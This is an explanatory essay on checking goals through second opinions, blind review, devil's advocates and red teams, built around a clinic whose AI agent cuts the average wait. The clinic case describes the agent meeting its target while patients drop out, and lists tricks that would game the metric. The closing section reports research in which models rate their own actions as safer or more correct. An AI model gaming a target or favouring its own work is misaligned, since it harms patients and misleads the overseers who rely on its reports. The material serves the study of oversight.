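Treatment decisions are closer to decisions about goals, and the evidence on whether second opinions help with them is weaker. *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* (Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues, 2017) reports on 485 patients in Brazil whose surgeons had recommended spinal surgery. A rehabilitation doctor and an orthopaedic surgeon who did not operate on spines each examined the patient without knowing the first surgeon's diagnosis or plan. The two then compared conclusions and tried to agree. If they favoured surgery or could not agree, the patient went to a board of nine spine surgeons. Of the 425 patients who completed the process, only 143 (34%) received a recommendation for surgery, and for 66 of those it was the operation the first surgeon had proposed.

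The hospital treated 166 patients, 67 with surgery and 99 with physiotherapy and other conservative care. Among those it could still reach a year later, average pain on a ten-point scale had fallen from 7 or more in both groups to 3.1 after surgery and 3.4 after conservative care, a difference that was not statistically significant. The patients who received conservative care do not seem to have suffered from avoiding surgery, but the hospital did not assign treatments at random, and the study did not follow the more than half of patients who went elsewhere. It also has no results for patients who had the operation against the second opinion, who would be the most useful comparison. Lenza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which opinion was more correct.

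*Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,414 patients, mostly with knee, back, hip or shoulder problems. Specialists disagreed with about two thirds of the original recommendations. Of the 221 patients who later reported which treatment they had chosen, about 60% had followed the second opinion, but they were no more satisfied with the result than the others. Satisfaction is a crude measure and the sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

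For *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023) had specialists review 120 second opinions given at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The specialists expected 42 patients to be better off as a result and two to be worse off, including one whose tumour bled during the wait for the second opinion. Jahanzeb's review describes the changes as having improved patients' prospects or reduced their suffering, but the specialists were predicting how a typical patient would do and did not check what happened. They were also judging their own hospital's advice.

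Reviews of the wider literature describe similar gaps. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* (Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues, 2022) found 12 studies, none of them randomised. Second opinions seemed to reduce operations in the short term, but some patients may only have postponed surgery. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) found 33 studies, none of which had a control group or looked for unintended consequences. So there is good evidence that outside doctors often disagree with the first doctor, and some evidence that they are more accurate when a case has a checkable answer. We still largely don't know whether they choose better treatments.

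### The second doctor's slant

Outside reviewers have their own opinions too. *Patient preferences and urologist recommendations among local-stage prostate cancer patients* (Ramsey, Zeliadt and colleagues, 2011) studied what urologists, the specialists who operate on the prostate, recommended to men with early cancer. According to Jahanzeb, the urologists recommended surgery to 71% of the men at first consultations and 91% at second opinions, including men with low-risk disease. They also offered fewer alternatives at second opinions.

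Jahanzeb describes this as an increase from one opinion to the next. But Ramsey and colleagues appear to have compared men who came for a first consultation with other men who came for a second opinion, so the figures don't show that the same patients got different advice the second time. Men who already leaned towards surgery may have been more likely to visit another urologist. Even so, a man who wants to know whether to have surgery at all won't get a neutral answer by asking another surgeon. He might do better to ask a radiation oncologist as well, though that doctor may favour radiation.

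A doctor's slant matters more if the patient defers to it. *Two specialists two recommendations* (2022) cites earlier research in which doctors' recommendations often influenced treatment more than patient factors did. A director could likewise end up with a goal that reflects what her reviewer values.

Elsewhere, reviewers seem to lean against surgery. The two doctors who first saw each patient in Brazil did not operate on spines. Lenza and colleagues admit that these doctors, as salaried employees of the hospital, might have wanted to show their worth by disputing private surgeons' advice. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, the specialists approved of 42 changes, of which 21 removed or reduced surgery and six added or extended it. This may simply have been better medicine, but the reviewers may also have shared the hospital's preference for gentler treatment.

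The clinic's board can partly allow for a reviewer's bias by asking beforehand which way the reviewer is likely to lean. An objection to the target means more from a manager who is proud of their own clinic's short waits than from a family doctor who has to fill in the longer form.

### Doctors who protect their colleagues

Some reviewers notice a disagreement with the first opinion but don't mention it. Jahanzeb summarises interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, who avoided reporting minor disagreements with the first doctor to protect their relationship with that colleague. In another Dutch study he cites, most of what second doctors said about the referring doctor was favourable. These comments may well have been sincere, but a patient can't tell whether the second doctor agrees with the first or is being tactful.

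Omitting differences that doctors called minor makes the published rates of disagreement too low, while selecting doubtful cases makes them too high for patients in general. Nobody knows how far these two effects cancel out. It's also hard to know how minor the omitted differences were, since the doctors had a reason to call them minor.

The clinic manager probably meets the director at regional meetings and may need a favour from her. If the board asks only whether the target is sound, the manager can say "broadly, yes" and leave out a worry about the longer form. The board could instead ask what the manager would have done differently, however small, and how much each point matters. The manager would then have to give an incomplete answer to a direct question to leave out a doubt.

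### Reading with and without the first opinion

In blind review, the reviewer judges before seeing what the principal or an earlier reviewer concluded. In *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012) tested whether knowing an earlier opinion matters. They gave doctors eight imaginary cases with no clearly best treatment and told some of the doctors what a colleague had advised. According to *Are Second-Opinions Objective?*, a summary of the same survey, 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists replied, about half of each specialty in Israel. According to Weyerstraß and colleagues, orthopaedic surgeons recommended a procedure more often if they knew the first doctor had recommended one. Knowing the earlier advice made no difference in some other cases. Vashitz and colleagues found that experienced doctors responded in much the same way as less experienced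 ones.

The largest study of real decisions, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), used records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. Two readers examined each woman's images. For about a third of the women, the computer hid the first reader's opinion from the second. If the readers disagreed about whether to recall a woman for more tests, a third reader or a group decided.

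| | Second reader blind | Second reader informed |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader disagreed when the first wanted a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Second reader wanted a recall when the first did not (estimate for a woman's first screening) | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Women recalled in the end | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Share of all known cancers that screening caught | 82.4% | 82.6% |

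Informed second readers were more likely to agree with a recall, so about 56 fewer cases went to a third opinion for every 1,000 women the first reader wanted to recall. The centres with blind reading recalled slightly fewer women and had slightly fewer false alarms, but caught about the same share of cancers.

Blinding may not have caused all of this. Most centres used only one of the two methods, and those that chose blind reading may have differed in other ways. First readers at the blind-reading centres also recalled fewer women (5.09% against 5.35%), even though they made their decisions before there was a second opinion. Cooper and colleagues suggest that these centres may have had more experienced staff or different patients, or that first readers behave differently when they know a colleague will see their answer. Results were similar at six centres that used both methods, which makes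 differences between centres a less likely explanation for the lower recall rate.

When the first reader had passed a woman, knowing this made almost no difference to the second reader's decision. This result is more relevant to a principal, because the director has usually passed her own goal and the board fears that the manager will pass it too. The English data give little reason to think that blind reading would catch more of what the director missed.

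An earlier Dutch study is more encouraging. As Cooper and colleagues report, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) found that screening caught 83% of cancers with blind second readers and 76% with informed ones. With blind readers, fewer cancers appeared between screenings (1.5 per 1,000 women screened, compared with 2.1), but there were more false alarms (26 per 1,000, compared with 22). The Dutch programme recalled a woman if either reader was suspicious, so a blind reader's extra suspicion led directly to more tests. In England, a third reader or a group could overrule that suspicion.

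Neither study settles how a director's approval would affect a reviewer. English first readers pass about 95% of women, so a second reader who sees a pass learns very little. The director's approval is just as predictable, but it comes with a written argument and her standing in the field. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found signs that standing matters. Second readers in north-east Scotland started without seeing the first opinion but could choose to look at it. Across 83,265 examinations, they agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced.

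De Vries and colleagues could not tell who had looked, and they found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected. Their data came from only 11 readers and did not include cancers that appeared between screenings, so they could easily have missed a link. Still, their results suggest that the clinic's board should not let the manager decide when to open the director's report. An unsure junior manager would be the most tempted to open it early.

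Blind review can only remove the correlated error that comes from one person seeing the other's answer. It doesn't make two people think differently. The Dutch radiologists in Coolen and colleagues' study read blind and still missed many of the same cancers.

### What a blind reviewer does not know

Hiding the principal's conclusion often means hiding facts as well, which leaves the outsider with even less context. The German specialists worked from scans and other records and never met the patients. Some of the recommendations they rejected may have made sense to a doctor who had watched the patient try to climb stairs. New auditors have a similar problem, and there is some evidence that they make more errors in their first year with a client.

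Even a full set of records can leave things out. In the Dutch breast cancer study, Heeg and colleagues could not compare the two hospitals' plans for the armpit lymph nodes because the referral letters did not describe them well enough. The letters also omitted the tumour's grade, a measure of how abnormal its cells look, for 42% of patients. *Analysis of motives and patient satisfaction in oncological second opinions* recommends that a second doctor who lacks information should contact the first before unsettling the patient with a different opinion. This is sensible, but the first doctor will probably explain the plan in the same conversation, and the second will then no longer be blind to it.

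At the clinic, the manager needs to know that a busy family doctor has retired, but not that the director considers the project a success. Insiders tend to mix facts with conclusions. An insider who says "Referrals always dip in spring" is making a claim that the manager can check against last year's counts, but is also implying that the missing patients are nothing to worry about.

### Judging first and hearing the reasons later

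Forensic scientists have a procedure called sequential unmasking, in which the examiner gets the information in stages and writes down a judgement at each one. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed it for DNA evidence in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008). DNA from a crime scene is often faint or mixed, so an examiner must decide which marks on the readout are real and which are noise. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's profile may be more willing to accept a doubtful mark that fits it.

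Under the procedure, the examiner first interprets the crime-scene sample alone and records which marks count. The examiner then sees the profiles of people whose DNA should be there anyway, such as the victim, and sees the suspect's profile last. Someone else who knows the case controls what the examiner sees and when. The examiner can change an interpretation later, but the original stays on file, so anyone can see what changed and at which stage.

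The best-known evidence comes from *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011), by Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian. In a real rape case, analysts who knew that another man had testified against the suspect concluded that the suspect could not be excluded as a source of the DNA in a mixed sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other examiners without the case background. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

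This shows how much such evidence leaves to judgement, but it supports sequential unmasking less strongly. The 17 examiners worked at a different laboratory, and no comparison group there heard the story, so the story may not explain the whole difference. Nobody knew the right answer, either. The experiment also tested leaving information out, whereas sequential unmasking mostly changes the order in which people receive it. The case for using it on goals therefore rests on the evidence that earlier opinions influence reviewers, and on the fact that changing the order takes little effort.

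Unlike forensic examiners, who can often work without knowing the story of the case, a goal reviewer needs to know the principal's reasons, because only the principal knows what she wants. The reviewer should see those reasons late in the process.

The clinic's board could divide its material into three packets and have someone other than the director assemble them. That person should include everything the manager asks for, because a director who chose the records could hide the problem by leaving out the referral counts.

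| Packet | What the manager receives | What the manager writes before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The purpose the director wrote in January ("people who need an appointment get one soon"), referral counts from the family doctors, waits for urgent and routine patients, and copies of the letter and form | Whether the clinic is serving its purpose better than in January, how sure the manager is, and what facts would change that view |
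| 2 | The target and the agent's progress report | Whether the target serves the purpose |
| 3 | The director's reasons for the target and her explanation of the figures | What has changed in the manager's view, and which fact changed it |

From the first packet, the manager sees that waits for urgent and routine patients haven't changed, while half of the routine referrals have disappeared. The manager writes that the clinic is doing worse and that the longer form is probably the cause, with about 80% confidence. Evidence that the missing patients had found care elsewhere would change this view.

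The manager learns from the second packet that the target is the average wait, and that it has fallen. Someone who had read the progress report first might have started by trying to explain the success. The manager has already seen that neither group is waiting less, and writes that the target rewards the clinic for losing patients.

In the third packet, the director explains that a family doctor who used to send 40 routine patients a month has retired and those patients now go to another hospital. The manager reduces the unexplained loss from 150 patients a month to 110 and keeps the objection. If the retired doctor had accounted for 140 of the missing patients, the manager might reasonably have withdrawn most of the objection, and the board would have avoided a false alarm.

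Suppose instead that the director gives the manager no new facts and explains only that the regional health board is delighted with the project. If the manager then drops the objection, the board can compare the two written judgements and see that nothing about the patients has changed. Without the earlier judgement, it couldn't tell whether the manager had learned something or given way. Lenza and colleagues had a similar problem in Brazil. Their two doctors examined each patient separately and then discussed the case, but the researchers did not record each doctor's opinion before the discussion, so they can't say how often the two had agreed.

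A manager who writes down a judgement may then want to defend it, as Staw's students may have done after justifying their first choice in writing. Asking the manager in advance which facts would change their mind should help, because a later change would then look like part of the plan.

The manager also can't be completely blind, because if the project is still running in month three, somebody must think it deserves to continue. The packets also take time. *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* reports that a German cancer centre needed a median of 225 minutes for each second opinion, though that involved far more medical detail than the clinic's figures would.

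By month six, the regular manager will already know the director's reasons and can no longer read blind. The board could send an updated first packet to another manager on its list, who would need only an afternoon to write a judgement. It could then ask the regular manager to explain any difference between that judgement and their own.

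## Assigned critics: devil's advocates and red teams

A manager who works through the three packets is free to conclude that the clinic's target is sound. If the board suspects that any clinic manager would conclude this, it can instead assign someone to argue against the target, regardless of that person's own view.

A devil's advocate usually belongs to the group making the decision, while a red team works separately and examines the plan as an opponent or outsider would. Sources define red teams differently. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) counts devil's advocates as one kind of red team, alongside teams that play the enemy and panels of experienced outsiders. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) calls a team that plays the enemy a red cell, and reserves "red team" for one that challenges an organisation's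 own plans and assumptions.

"Devil's advocate", the older of the two terms, comes from the Catholic Church. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Church began in 1587 to have someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the miracles were fraudulent. It dropped the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Hitchens believed his objections, whereas a devil's advocate is assigned to object, and psychologists have since tested whether that difference matters.

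### How the procedures work

In devil's advocacy, the group first sets out its preferred option and the assumptions behind it. One member presents a case against the option, the others answer, and the group then keeps, changes or drops it. The critic doesn't have to propose an alternative, though a related method called dialectical inquiry requires one. At the clinic, a devil's advocate could argue that the average wait fell because patients stopped coming. In a dialectical inquiry, the critic would also have to suggest another target, such as the number of people treated within a month of referral.

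Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

A red team's sponsor sets the question, decides what the team may see and receives the findings. The team studies the plan on its own, looks for ways it could fail, and discusses its findings with the people who run the plan. The Defense Science Board describes a longer job for the rarer case where a whole organisation may need to change course. The team establishes how urgent the problem is, develops alternatives and compares them with the present course, and collects opposing views, including valid ones that people are reluctant to voice. It then leads the discussion towards a choice, plans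 the change, manages it until the organisation can take over, and disbands.

By the time such a team is planning the change, it is no longer independent. It helped choose the new goal and is carrying it out, so it is in the same position as the people it set out to review. If the clinic's reviewer persuades the board to adopt a new target and stays on to introduce it, the board needs someone else to review that target.

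### Sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth had long doubted that role-played disagreement works, and in 1998 she tested it with graduate students at Berkeley. Spirituality & Health recounts that groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed a personal injury case by computer and had to agree on compensation. They chose from eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000.

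The messages each participant saw from the other three were scripted. In one version, everybody agreed with the participant. In another, one person argued for a high award and appeared to mean it. In the third, that person used the same arguments, but the participant knew that the experimenter had asked for them.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the position they already held. If the clinic's director reacts the same way, she will leave the meeting with a better defence of her target.

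The devil's advocate may have failed because nobody knew what she really thought. To test this, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who kept her own opinion to herself, one known to disagree with the case she was making, and one known to believe it. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same comments in every version. The participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

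Only the people who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and their solutions were also more creative. The kind of devil's advocate made no difference. Even when the critic believed what she said and her listeners knew it, she had no such effect if the experimenter had asked her to speak.

One explanation is that people see no point in engaging with someone who is playing a part, since they can't change that person's mind. Another is that sincere disagreement is itself evidence. Suppose that 20 of 100 goals are flawed, and that a reviewer who speaks freely objects to 15 of the flawed goals and 8 of the sound ones. When this reviewer objects, the chance that the goal is flawed rises from 20% to about 65% (15 of 23). A devil's advocate objects to all 100, so the board learns nothing from the objection itself and has to weigh the arguments. It is therefore partly reasonable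 for listeners to pay less attention to a role-player.

Nemeth's scripts isolate the effect of sincerity, but they also remove most of what an assigned critic could contribute. A real devil's advocate with a week to prepare might find the referral count, but the one in the experiment could type only what the researchers had written. The participants' task was also to produce solutions, and a director with five imaginative ways to shorten the average wait may still have the wrong goal.

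### Dissent in groups that talk to each other

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, in 67 groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately favoured the same option before they met, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then measured how much each group sought information that supported the option it already preferred.

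Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. Confidence helped to explain the difference, presumably because people feel less sure of themselves when they have just discovered that a colleague disagrees. Because of who took part, this result is more relevant to a working organisation than most laboratory research on dissent, but it concerns only what groups looked for. Schultze and colleagues found that responsibility for a failing choice biased how people judged information, not how they searched for it. So if a dissenter gets the director to ask for the referral count, she may still not take it seriously.

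*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied a situation closer to the principal's. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used these answers to form groups of three that either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. The groups then made a series of decisions. Escalation fell in groups that had both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

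This is a problem for a board that wants an easy safeguard, because appointing one of the director's loyal colleagues as devil's advocate supplies the procedure without the disagreement. Combining the two may work because a dissenter raises doubts and the procedure makes the others address them, though the experiment doesn't establish that. As in Staw's experiment, less escalation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

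A dissenter can be useful even when mistaken. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. The facts that identified the best candidate were divided among the members, so no one could recognise that candidate alone. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different favourites did so significantly more often, even when no member had initially favoured the best candidate, and more often still when someone had. A single dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making groups discuss the case more intensively.

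At the clinic, too, each person knows only part of the problem. A receptionist has noticed that the phone rings less, a family doctor has given up on the longer form halfway through, and the director knows what the target was for. Even if the receptionist wrongly blames the new telephone system, the argument that follows may prompt the family doctor to mention the form.

Disagreement hasn't always helped. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of puzzle in 1985, 83% of groups found the best option when every member had all the facts, compared with 18% when the facts were scattered. Groups set up to disagree did no better (12%) than groups set up to agree (24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the method of creating disagreement didn't work properly.

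### What an assigned critic is still good for

These experiments mostly compare assigned critics with sincere ones, and so far the assigned critics look like a poor substitute. But a board often has no sincere critic available, and assigned critics do better than no critic at all. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a review by Charles Schwenk (1990), who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. The usual alternative in this research is an expert whose recommendation goes unchallenged.

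Roberto (2012) describes an experiment, run with Waddell and Yoon, in which groups tried to solve a mystery with scattered clues. In some groups, one member was told to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. Those groups did much better than groups without such a member.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from fifty years of research. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies in organisations favour dialectical inquiry. The experimental groups were mostly students and had no real leader, whereas the case studies involved managers with a stake in the outcome. Either difference could explain the disagreement, as could the weaker controls in case studies.

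Most of these results are compatible. Sincere dissent beats assigned dissent, and assigned dissent generally beats none. The exception is Nemeth's work, where the devil's advocate achieved nothing or made people more defensive. This may be partly because Nemeth measured how broadly people thought, whereas the more favourable studies mostly measured the quality of an answer. An advocate who brings in a fact or exposes a bad assumption can improve an answer without making anyone more open-minded. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that devil's advocacy gives a discussion more structure, which might itself account for some of the benefit.

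That suggests using assigned critics to find things out and sincere ones to change minds. A deputy who agrees with the director about the target can still list the target's assumptions well and ask who has checked them, but the board shouldn't expect the deputy's speech to make the director less confident.

The role also offers some protection. An employee who privately thinks the target is foolish may find it easier to say so as the appointed critic, but her objection may then carry less weight than it would have as her own opinion. The board should let her speak without the title if she is willing to do so openly, though an objection made in the role is still better than silence.

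Nemeth describes a more demanding substitute in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, people who have decided to buy a stock spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this is about as close as one can get to a real dissenter. She gives no evidence that the practice improved the firm's investments, and the memo writers have already made up their minds, but several days of work are more likely to turn up a new fact than ten minutes of role-play.

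### What makes red teams succeed or fail

Red teams avoid some of these problems because they have their own time, staff and access to information. But the Defense Science Board was unimpressed by how the US military had used them, and its chairman called the record "mixed at best".

Some teams didn't take the job seriously, perhaps because nobody had explained it to them. Members of the Board's task force recalled that the red teams they had served on were rarely given a clear objective. Other teams were captured by the bureaucracy or tried to work out what their sponsor wanted to hear. A team could also be too independent, and end up so far removed from the decision that it was just another outside critic. The Board thought the main difficulty was balancing independence against contact with the people under review.

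The longest-lasting example of a red team is a US Navy programme that began in the early 1970s to look for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The team had stable funding, detailed access to the submarine programme and freedom to criticise it. It answered to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management but could order changes.

One missile defence project lacked that last link. Small groups of young engineers, working without classified information, designed devices to defeat American missile defences and often built them from commercially available parts. Some of the devices worked in flight tests, but the Board couldn't tell whether the work had much effect on the programme.

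Other exercises failed because the organisers wouldn't let the opposing side win. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy spent four days rehearsing its plans in a war game. The presiding admiral overruled the umpires when their decisions went against Japan. Somebody asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, as they later did in the battle, but the answer was vague and nobody prepared for that possibility. Many officers left the war game with doubts but kept quiet about them. The Board found a similar fault in an American exercise called Millennium Challenge 2002, which the organisers had billed as an experiment but controlled so tightly that the team playing the enemy could not act freely.

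The Board wants red teams to start before an organisation has invested so much that changing direction is painful, but warns that a heavy-handed team can kill a promising idea too early. The clinic faces the same trade-off. In January the objections would be easy to act on but mostly speculative. By month six the referral count would have settled some of them, but several hundred patients would have been worse off.

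The Board's advice is sensible, but it rests almost entirely on cases and on the experience of people who had served on red teams. The historical cases come from battles whose outcomes everybody knows. If the Japanese had won at Midway, the battle would make a poor warning, even though their war game would have been just as bad. To find out whether red teams help, researchers would need to compare similar plans with and without one, and the Board had no such comparison.

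Two of the successes it cites are also odd examples. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy asked his brother Robert and his adviser Ted Sorensen to draft a reply to the Soviet leader, and used their version instead of the State Department's. Both men had already objected to the State Department's approach. They were sincere dissenters, so the case supports Nemeth's conclusion at least as well as it supports red teams. The Board also praised a 1998 commission on missile threats for its influence. Donald Rumsfeld had chaired that commission, and by 2003 he was the defense secretary the Board was advising. This doesn't make the praise wrong, but the Board was not an independent judge of his commission.

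### Red teaming without a red team

The UK Ministry of Defence used to centre its guidance on formal red teams. Its 2021 handbook moves away from them because they take time to assemble and organisations often can't spare the people. It instead encourages everyone to adopt a "red team mindset" and use quick techniques in their daily work. One technique is to have everyone in a meeting speak once before anyone speaks twice, with the most senior people speaking last. This might stop a junior employee at the clinic from echoing the director.

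The change brings the guidance closer to self-review. The ministry defines red teaming as the *independent* application of critical thinking techniques, and still prefers a separate team for complex problems. A director who applies the techniques to her own target has a better checklist, but she still has the same beliefs and the same reason to defend the target. The ministry provides a list of questions for self-criticism, covering evidence, gaps, assumptions and other explanations, but acknowledges that the technique is only as good as the honesty of the people using it.

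The handbook introduces its techniques with psychology experiments, such as one in which about half of the people counting basketball passes failed to see someone in a gorilla suit. These experiments show that people make the errors the techniques are meant to prevent, but not that the techniques work. The handbook also contains a basic historical error. It says that Egypt and Jordan jointly started the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but the attackers were Egypt and Syria.

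The handbook cites the 2016 Chilcot report on the Iraq war, which criticised the government for presenting its intelligence with unjustified certainty. The handbook claims that red teaming might have produced a better outcome, which is plausible but impossible to test. Britain's defence secretary now gets independent advice from an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which uses war games and red teams to test strategies before the military carries them out, according to the Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and red teaming* (2023). This arrangement meets the Board's demand for a sponsor who can act.

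### Israel's office for contrary opinions

The 1973 war also led to the best-known permanent devil's advocate. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not attack until it had the weapons to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Its analysts explained away the forces gathering on both borders. After the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the failure, the intelligence directorate set up a small office to argue against the directorate's prevailing assessments.

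Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The office criticises the analysts' work and writes papers that reach the opposite conclusion. It also examines sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Its staff are experienced officers whom the analysts respect, and its memos go straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision makers. As described, the office is close to what the Defense Science Board asked for four years earlier.

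Hamas nevertheless took Israel by surprise on 7 October 2023, so such an office is no guarantee. The surprise alone does not show whether the office missed the danger or warned of it and was ignored. The remedy for the first failure would be different people or better information, and for the second it would be a duty on somebody to respond.

The evidence about dissent elsewhere in the directorate is clearer. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in *The New York Times* in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year in advance and judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely resembled the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza dismissed her concerns, even though she was a sincere dissenter with new facts, which the experimental evidence suggests is the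 best kind of critic.

The office argues only against intelligence assessments, so it can dispute whether an enemy is deterred. Whether the government should stake the country's safety on deterrence is a policy question for ministers, so the office could do its job perfectly without ever challenging that goal.

### Questioning the goal as well as the plan

Most assigned critics test a plan against its stated goal, so they can miss a flaw in the goal itself. According to the Defense Science Board, the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor succeeded on the terms its planners had rehearsed, sinking or disabling most of the American battleships. The attack was meant to break American morale and force a compromise peace, but one Japanese planner pointed out that it would destroy any hope of a compromise. A war game scored by counting ships can't reveal that kind of flaw, even if the umpires are honest.

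The table shows the question each format would tend to lead to at the clinic, though a sponsor can always ask for something else.

| Format | Likely question at the clinic | Does it reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate against the agent's plan | Why might the longer form fail to reduce the average wait? | No |
| Dialectical inquiry | What other plan would reduce the average wait? | Only if the rival plan may have a different aim |
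| Red cell playing a family doctor | How would I get my patients past the longer form? | Sometimes, by showing who the plan harms |
| Red team for a single project | Could the agent reduce the average sooner or for less money? | No |
| Red team for the whole organisation | Should the clinic be trying to reduce the average? | Yes |

The Board's comparison of its last two kinds of team explains why organisations use the project kind more readily. A project team works with cost, time and quality, and its sponsor soon learns whether it was right. A team that questions a whole organisation deals with values, politics and power, and sometimes finds that the senior leadership is the problem. It needs the chief executive or the organisation's board as its sponsor, and may not know for years whether it succeeded.

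The clinic can get some of the benefit with less upheaval by having a critic look for ways to reach the target without helping anyone. A red team usually tries to stop a plan from reaching its target instead. Turning away every routine patient would cut January's average from 47.5 days to 10. Counting 100 same-day phone calls as appointments, alongside the month's 400 patients, would cut it to 38 without anyone being seen sooner. A critic could work out both tricks by hand in an hour, before the agent had sent any letters.

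The UK handbook's issue redefinition technique is meant to widen a search for information, but its steps also help separate a goal from its wording. The user rephrases the problem, asks a series of "why" and "how" questions, looks at the wider context, breaks the problem into parts and reverses it. Asking why the clinic wants a shorter average wait leads back to patients who get worse while they wait. The wider context includes people who never join the list. Splitting the average shows that neither urgent nor routine patients are being seen sooner, and reversing the problem leads to the critic's pencil exercise.

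### A brief for the clinic

The board's instructions to the reviewer will largely decide whether any of this happens. If it writes "Please review the waiting-time project", it will probably get advice on shortening waiting times. It could instead send something like this:

> The clinic wants people who need an appointment to get one soon, and the director has asked an AI agent to cut the average wait. Please tell us whether we should want it cut, not how to cut it faster. Imagine that the average has fallen to 30 days and our patients are worse off. Describe the most likely ways this could have happened, using only steps the agent can take. For each one, name a figure that would reveal it, and get that figure from someone other than the agent or the director. Find someone who sincerely thinks the target is a mistake, preferably a family doctor or a patient, and report their case in words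 they would accept. Then give us your own opinion of the target. Your fee is the same whether you find it sound or flawed. If you think it is flawed, tell us what you would do instead and what evidence would change your mind. Send your report to the board and the director on the same day. The board will reply in writing within two weeks.

Because the manager has been assigned to imagine a failure, they can describe it without seeming to attack the director. The manager is then asked for a personal opinion, because if a reviewer were told only to object, the board couldn't tell a serious flaw from an objection raised just to complete the assignment. The manager may not sincerely disagree, so the family doctor or patient provides that dissent.

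The brief names the target, so the board should withhold it until the manager has written a judgement on the first packet. If the board sends it in January, there will be no referral losses to count yet. The manager can still identify the figures to watch, though, and the board can start collecting them before the agent writes to the family doctors.

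## AI systems as reviewers of goals

The board has to find a manager from another clinic, and that manager needs time for each review. An AI system could read the same packets in minutes, as often as the board liked. The board could ask the agent that runs the bookings to review its own work, start a new session with the same model, use another developer's model, or give the manager an AI assistant. A session is one continuous conversation, and a new session contains nothing from the old one unless someone copies it in.

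Most of the research tests whether models can find mistakes in code or answer questions with known answers, which is closer to catching execution errors than to judging goals. A few studies of forecasts, personal advice and investment decisions are closer to the director's problem.

### The working agent reviews itself

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how ten models rate an action that appears to be their own. The researchers changed only the action's place in the conversation. Sometimes a user presented it in a new conversation and asked for a rating, and sometimes it appeared as the model's own previous turn or in the same reply as the rating. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. All ten did so in some tests, though not in every one.

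In one experiment, models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated them for correctness, and the researchers ran the software's own tests to see which fixes worked. They then calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. A perfect rater scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

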